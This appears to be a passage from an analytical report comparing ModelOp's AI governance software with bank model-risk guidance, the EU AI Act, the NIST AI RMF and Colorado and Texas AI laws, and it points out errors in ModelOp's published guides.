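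| Conceptual soundness | The validation report and proof of approval | Judge whether the design, assumptions and data make sense |
| Monitoring and outcomes analysis | Scheduled tests, results and alerts | Set acceptable limits and decide what to do when a model misses them |
| Effective challenge | A record of who reviewed the model and what they decided | Find the flaws and get them fixed |
| Vendor models | The vendor's documents and the bank's test results | Get enough information to judge whether the model suits the bank |

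Conceptual soundness shows why the judgement matters. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If developers train a credit model on past borrowers alone, the model may be wrong about the sort of applicants the bank used to turn down. It could still pass every automatic test, because the test data would also come from past borrowers. A validator needs to notice the gap and ask whether the bank plans to use the model on a wider group of people.

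An AI agent, such as those ModelOp added to its review process in June, might also notice the problem. But effective challenge also requires getting something done about it. SR 26-2 describes reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Even if an agent writes an excellent objection, someone with authority still has to make the lending department fix the model or stop using it.

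The new guidance also makes proof of a separate sign-off somewhat less valuable. It says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, "rather than on organizational structure". A workflow can show that the credit model went to another department, but a supervisor assessing the quality of the validation would want to read the review itself.

The guidance is even harder to follow for vendor models. It treats understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance as part of sound practice, even though the vendor may keep some of this secret. CRA considers this a demanding standard for small banks, which have little leverage over a large supplier.

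### The case for ModelOp's approach

ModelOp can fairly reply that most of the work it supports hasn't changed. Orrick says effective challenge, validation and model governance generally remain, with more flexibility in how banks carry them out. The guidance still covers inventories, documentation and monitoring. A bank can keep the workflows it set up for SR 11-7, though it may want to remove steps for less important models and could replace an automatic annual review with one whose timing depends on the model.

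In some ways the new guidance, SR 26-2, suits Minimum Viable Governance better than SR 11-7 did. SR 26-2 and Minimum Viable Governance both call for light treatment of low-risk systems and closer scrutiny of the rest. SR 26-2 also leaves more decisions to the bank, so it helps to have a record of why staff classified a model as immaterial and who agreed.

Banks also have reason to include generative AI in the inventory, even though the guidance excludes it. CRA recommends a single inventory that records each use of AI, its purpose and the people it affects, so that a bank can match the same record to whichever rules apply. This is especially useful for international banks, because Canada's guidance treats almost any algorithm that processes data as a model. CRA sells advice on model governance, so it benefits when banks do more of it, but the recommendation makes sense because the agent that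 calls the credit model could easily be left off every list if each team kept its own.

In a single inventory, each record needs to show which rules apply to the system and which controls the bank has chosen for itself. The credit model's record would cite SR 26-2, and the assistant's would cite the bank's own AI policy. ModelOp says its software can select controls by type of system, so the software should be able to make this distinction, even though ModelOp doesn't make it in its marketing.

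## How far does the software go towards the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and state laws?

To apply the EU AI Act to a system, a bank needs to know what the system is for and whether the bank is its provider, its deployer or both. Suppose the bank in the earlier example also lends to people in the EU. It built the credit-scoring model and uses it to decide on loans, so it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

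### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The EU AI Act sets heavy requirements for two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

The European Commission's online copy of the classification rules, *Article 6*, includes an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The credit model doesn't qualify because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting from someone's personal data whether they will repay a loan is profiling.

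The generative assistant is probably not high-risk while it only summarises policy documents. However, under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the purpose that the provider specifies. If the bank had bought the assistant and then repurposed it to choose who gets a loan, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would have to share its technical documentation and the system's known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. This rule is in the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), which amended the Act in July.

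ModelOp's inventory can record a system's risk category and the vendor's terms, and a workflow can stop the system until someone enters them. The bank still has to make the legal judgement and notice when staff start using a system for something new. It has little official help with this. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in September.

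### The credit model's duties beside MVG

As of March 2026, ModelOp's guide to the EU AI Act gives fairly complete lists of duties. The table compares the main duties for the credit model with what MVG's inventory, light controls and reporting can supply.

| Duty | Who has it | What MVG can supply | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | A list of risks, owners and plans | Find the risks and reduce them |
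| Data governance | Provider | A record of the data sets | Make sure the data represents the people who will apply |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Storage, and a check that the file exists | Write documents that show how the model meets the Act |
| Logs | Both | A record of where the logs are | Build a model that logs events automatically, and keep the logs |
| Human oversight | Both | Proof that someone has the job | Design the model so that loan officers can overrule it, and give them the authority to do so |
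| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Test results and alerts | Decide what is good enough and achieve it |
| Conformity assessment | Provider | A block on release until the papers are on file | Carry out the assessment and sign the declaration |
| Monitoring | Both | Scheduled tests and reports | Fix problems and report serious incidents |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer | A form and a reminder | Work out whom the model could harm, and how |

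The software helps most with documentation, the risk list and monitoring, where much of the work is collecting information and keeping it up to date. It helps much less with conformity assessment, in which a provider checks before release that its system meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the bank would assess the credit model itself. The bank would also have to draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the model, according to *Article 16*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provider duties. ModelOp tells providers to "obtain" the declaration, which makes it sound as if someone else issues it.

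A signed declaration on file could still be wrong. If nobody outside the development team has checked whether the model works, as in the earlier example, the bank has little basis for declaring it accurate.

A reviewer who approves the credit model in ModelOp Center decides whether the bank may use it at all. The Act also requires human oversight of the model in use, so a loan officer needs to understand a score well enough to question and overrule it. An officer who sees only the word "decline" and has two minutes for each application can't do this, no matter how many people approved the model beforehand.

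The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so a ready-made template can't supply the pass mark. Technical standards should eventually help. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Passing a ModelOp template doesn't bring that presumption. The EU cited the standards' delay as one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

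ModelOp's guide leaves the fundamental rights impact assessment out of its list of deployer duties, though it mentions these assessments further down. Lenders must carry one out before using AI for credit scoring. A form in the software would suit this duty quite well, since the EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for it and lenders can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

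The list also leaves out the right to an explanation. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended Act, sets out this right for people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system. An applicant the bank refuses could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. ModelOp's audit report describes the model, so the bank would need a separate record of how it decided the applicant's case.

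ModelOp ends its guide with eight steps for high-risk AI, including risk assessments, detailed records and human oversight. It says these steps show "what must be done to comply", but they leave out conformity assessment and registration, which it lists earlier on the same page. In its glossary, as of April 2026, ModelOp claims only that the software "supports compliance" by helping organisations catalogue, monitor and govern their AI. That claim is closer to what the table shows.

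### Errors in ModelOp's EU guide

The most serious mistake in ModelOp's guide is that it treats systems exempt from high-risk status as the "limited risk" tier, whose main duty is to tell people that they are interacting with AI. The Act's transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content are separate from the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before release and register the system. The Digital Omnibus simplified these duties but kept them.

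For example, a bank might use AI to check whether loan applications have missing pages. If this is a narrow procedural task, the bank has to write down why the system is exempt and register it. A bank that followed ModelOp's guide might put a notice on its website instead. The guide also leaves out the rule on profiling, so a reader could wrongly exempt a system that scores people. Customers can use the risk category to select controls in the software, so a system in the wrong category could pass all its checks and score 100%.

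ModelOp also defines deployers as companies that build AI systems into their own products or services. Under the Act, a company that uses a purchased AI system in its work is a deployer even if it sells nothing containing AI. An employer that screens job applicants with a vendor's program might not realise from ModelOp's definition that it is a deployer.

ModelOp gives the maximum fine under the EU AI Act as €40 million or 7% of annual turnover in one place, and €35 million or 7% in another. The lower figure is correct and applies to prohibited uses of AI. The error makes no difference to most of ModelOp's customers, because large companies face whichever amount is higher, and 7% exceeds €40 million once turnover passes about €571 million.

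Another error could matter more to a large bank. ModelOp lists fines of €20 million or 4% of turnover for violations involving data or transparency, but the Act has no such tier. The maximum fine for breaching the main provider or deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, not the €400 million implied by ModelOp's figure.

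ModelOp's guide says the duties for Annex III systems start in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2027. These dates were correct in March, but the Digital Omnibus moved the first to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The guide also puts regulated products under Annex III, so a reader could apply the wrong new date to them.

A credit model that the bank lawfully puts into service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless the bank significantly changes the model's design on or after that date. ModelOp's saved versions could help show when the bank first used the model and what it changed later, but someone would still have to decide whether a change was significant.

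Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans began in February 2025, and new bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026. ModelOp's March list of prohibited uses predates the new bans, so a customer still using it would need to add them.

### What NIST asks for

The NIST framework has no fines or legal deadlines. Its central chapter, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes under four functions.

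The govern function covers the whole organisation and calls for policies, trained staff, clear responsibilities and senior leaders who are accountable for decisions about AI risk. MVG closely matches one of the function's outcomes, a way to inventory AI systems. It offers less help with staff training or with getting feedback from people outside the team that built a system.

An organisation maps a system's risks by working out what the system is for, whom it could help or harm, and whether to build it. ModelOp's record has fields for the purpose, limitations and risks. For the credit model, the bank would also need to consider the applicants, who never see the form and may know about problems that the developers don't.

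The NIST framework's measure function involves testing a system before release and regularly afterwards. The tests cover areas such as reliability, security, privacy and bias, and the organisation also documents risks that it can't measure. ModelOp Center can schedule many of the tests and store the results, but people have to choose tests that fit how the bank uses the model.

An organisation then has to manage the risks by deciding which to deal with first, planning for failures and having a way to turn a system off. MVG's reports can help set priorities. But ModelOp's example annual review has no step for turning off a rejected model, so the bank would need to add one.

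### What a pass or fail leaves out

ModelOp's *NIST AI RMF* guide, as it stood in August 2026, correctly describes the framework as non-binding but also calls it "prescriptive". That word is a poor description, because organisations can choose which outcomes to pursue, and NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

A company may still want to turn the framework into a checklist. Pass/fail checks will find a model that nobody has tested for bias, but they can miss a bad result. Suppose the bank tests the credit model and finds it approves 60% of men but only 50% of women with similar finances. If the rule requires only a bias test with documented results, the model passes. The bank could add a rule that limits the gap, but it would have to choose the limit and decide what to do about a model that exceeds it.

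Outcomes for the whole organisation also fit poorly into a score for one system. If the bank adds a staff training rule to every system's score, one training course could raise all the scores. And if the bank sensibly decides that an outcome doesn't matter for a low-risk system, it has to either accept a failed check or remove the rule.

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is relevant to the generative assistant, which the bank guidance SR 26-2 leaves out. The profile, which ModelOp's guide summarises, covers 12 risks, including made-up content and leaks of private data. The bank could use the profile to choose tests for the assistant.

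In July 2026, NIST announced on its website that a revised version of its AI Risk Management Framework was in progress, but gave no publication date. ModelOp's August guide doesn't mention the revision.

### Colorado's replacement law

Carahsoft still listed the "Colorado AI Act" among ModelOp's framework packs in October 2026. The law of that name, passed in 2024, never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before the old law was due to take effect on 30 June. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

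Some people also call the new law the Colorado AI Act, so ModelOp's pack may be up to date despite the label. But in January 2026 ModelOp's public guide, *US State Level AI Regulations*, gave the start date as 1 February, although Colorado had already postponed the law to June.

Colorado's old law would have required risk-management programmes for high-risk systems. The law firm Constangy writes in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* that the new one concentrates on notices, records and human review. It covers technology that uses personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations for important decisions about people, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

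*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes the duties under Colorado's new AI law. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data. Deployers must notify people before using the technology for decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance or loans. If the result is unfavourable, deployers have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language. People can then ask for corrections to their personal data and for a "meaningful human review".

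An inventory would help the bank find the systems the law covers and keep the developers' documents together. But most of these duties concern a decision about one person. If the credit model contributes to turning down an applicant in Denver, the bank needs to know what data the model used, which version produced the score and when to send the explanation. ModelOp's saved versions could identify the version. The bank's lending system would need to supply the rest, and an employee would need to carry out any review.

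The attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The details were still unsettled in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to give companies at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the law's start date.

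California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day. ModelOp's January guide to state laws omits them but covers a separate California law on training data.

### Texas and federal pre-emption

ModelOp names two Texas laws that have little in common. House Bill 2060 set up a temporary advisory council and required state agencies to report by July 2024 which automated decision systems they used. ModelOp correctly said that this law started with an inventory, but the duty fell on state agencies rather than private companies.

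TRAIGA, which also covers private companies, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It bans particular uses of AI, such as social scoring by government, and requires disclosure of AI in government services, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws*. The attorney general can seek penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 for each violation, but a company that fixes the problem within 60 days of notice avoids them.

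TRAIGA's bans depend heavily on what a company intended, according to the compliance firm Captain Compliance. A gap in the credit model's approval rates would therefore probably not violate TRAIGA by itself, though older laws against discrimination in lending could still apply. An inventory can show the purpose staff gave for the model and who approved it, which would be useful evidence, but an innocent description doesn't prove what the developers intended.

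Captain Compliance also writes that following the NIST framework can help a company defend itself under TRAIGA. This is one of the better arguments for ModelOp's NIST template, because records of voluntary work could then have legal value. The company would still need to show that it did the work the records describe.

Federal policy adds some uncertainty. WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* reports that President Trump has signed two executive orders intended to limit state regulation of AI. It predicts that the courts will decide whether a president can override state laws this way.
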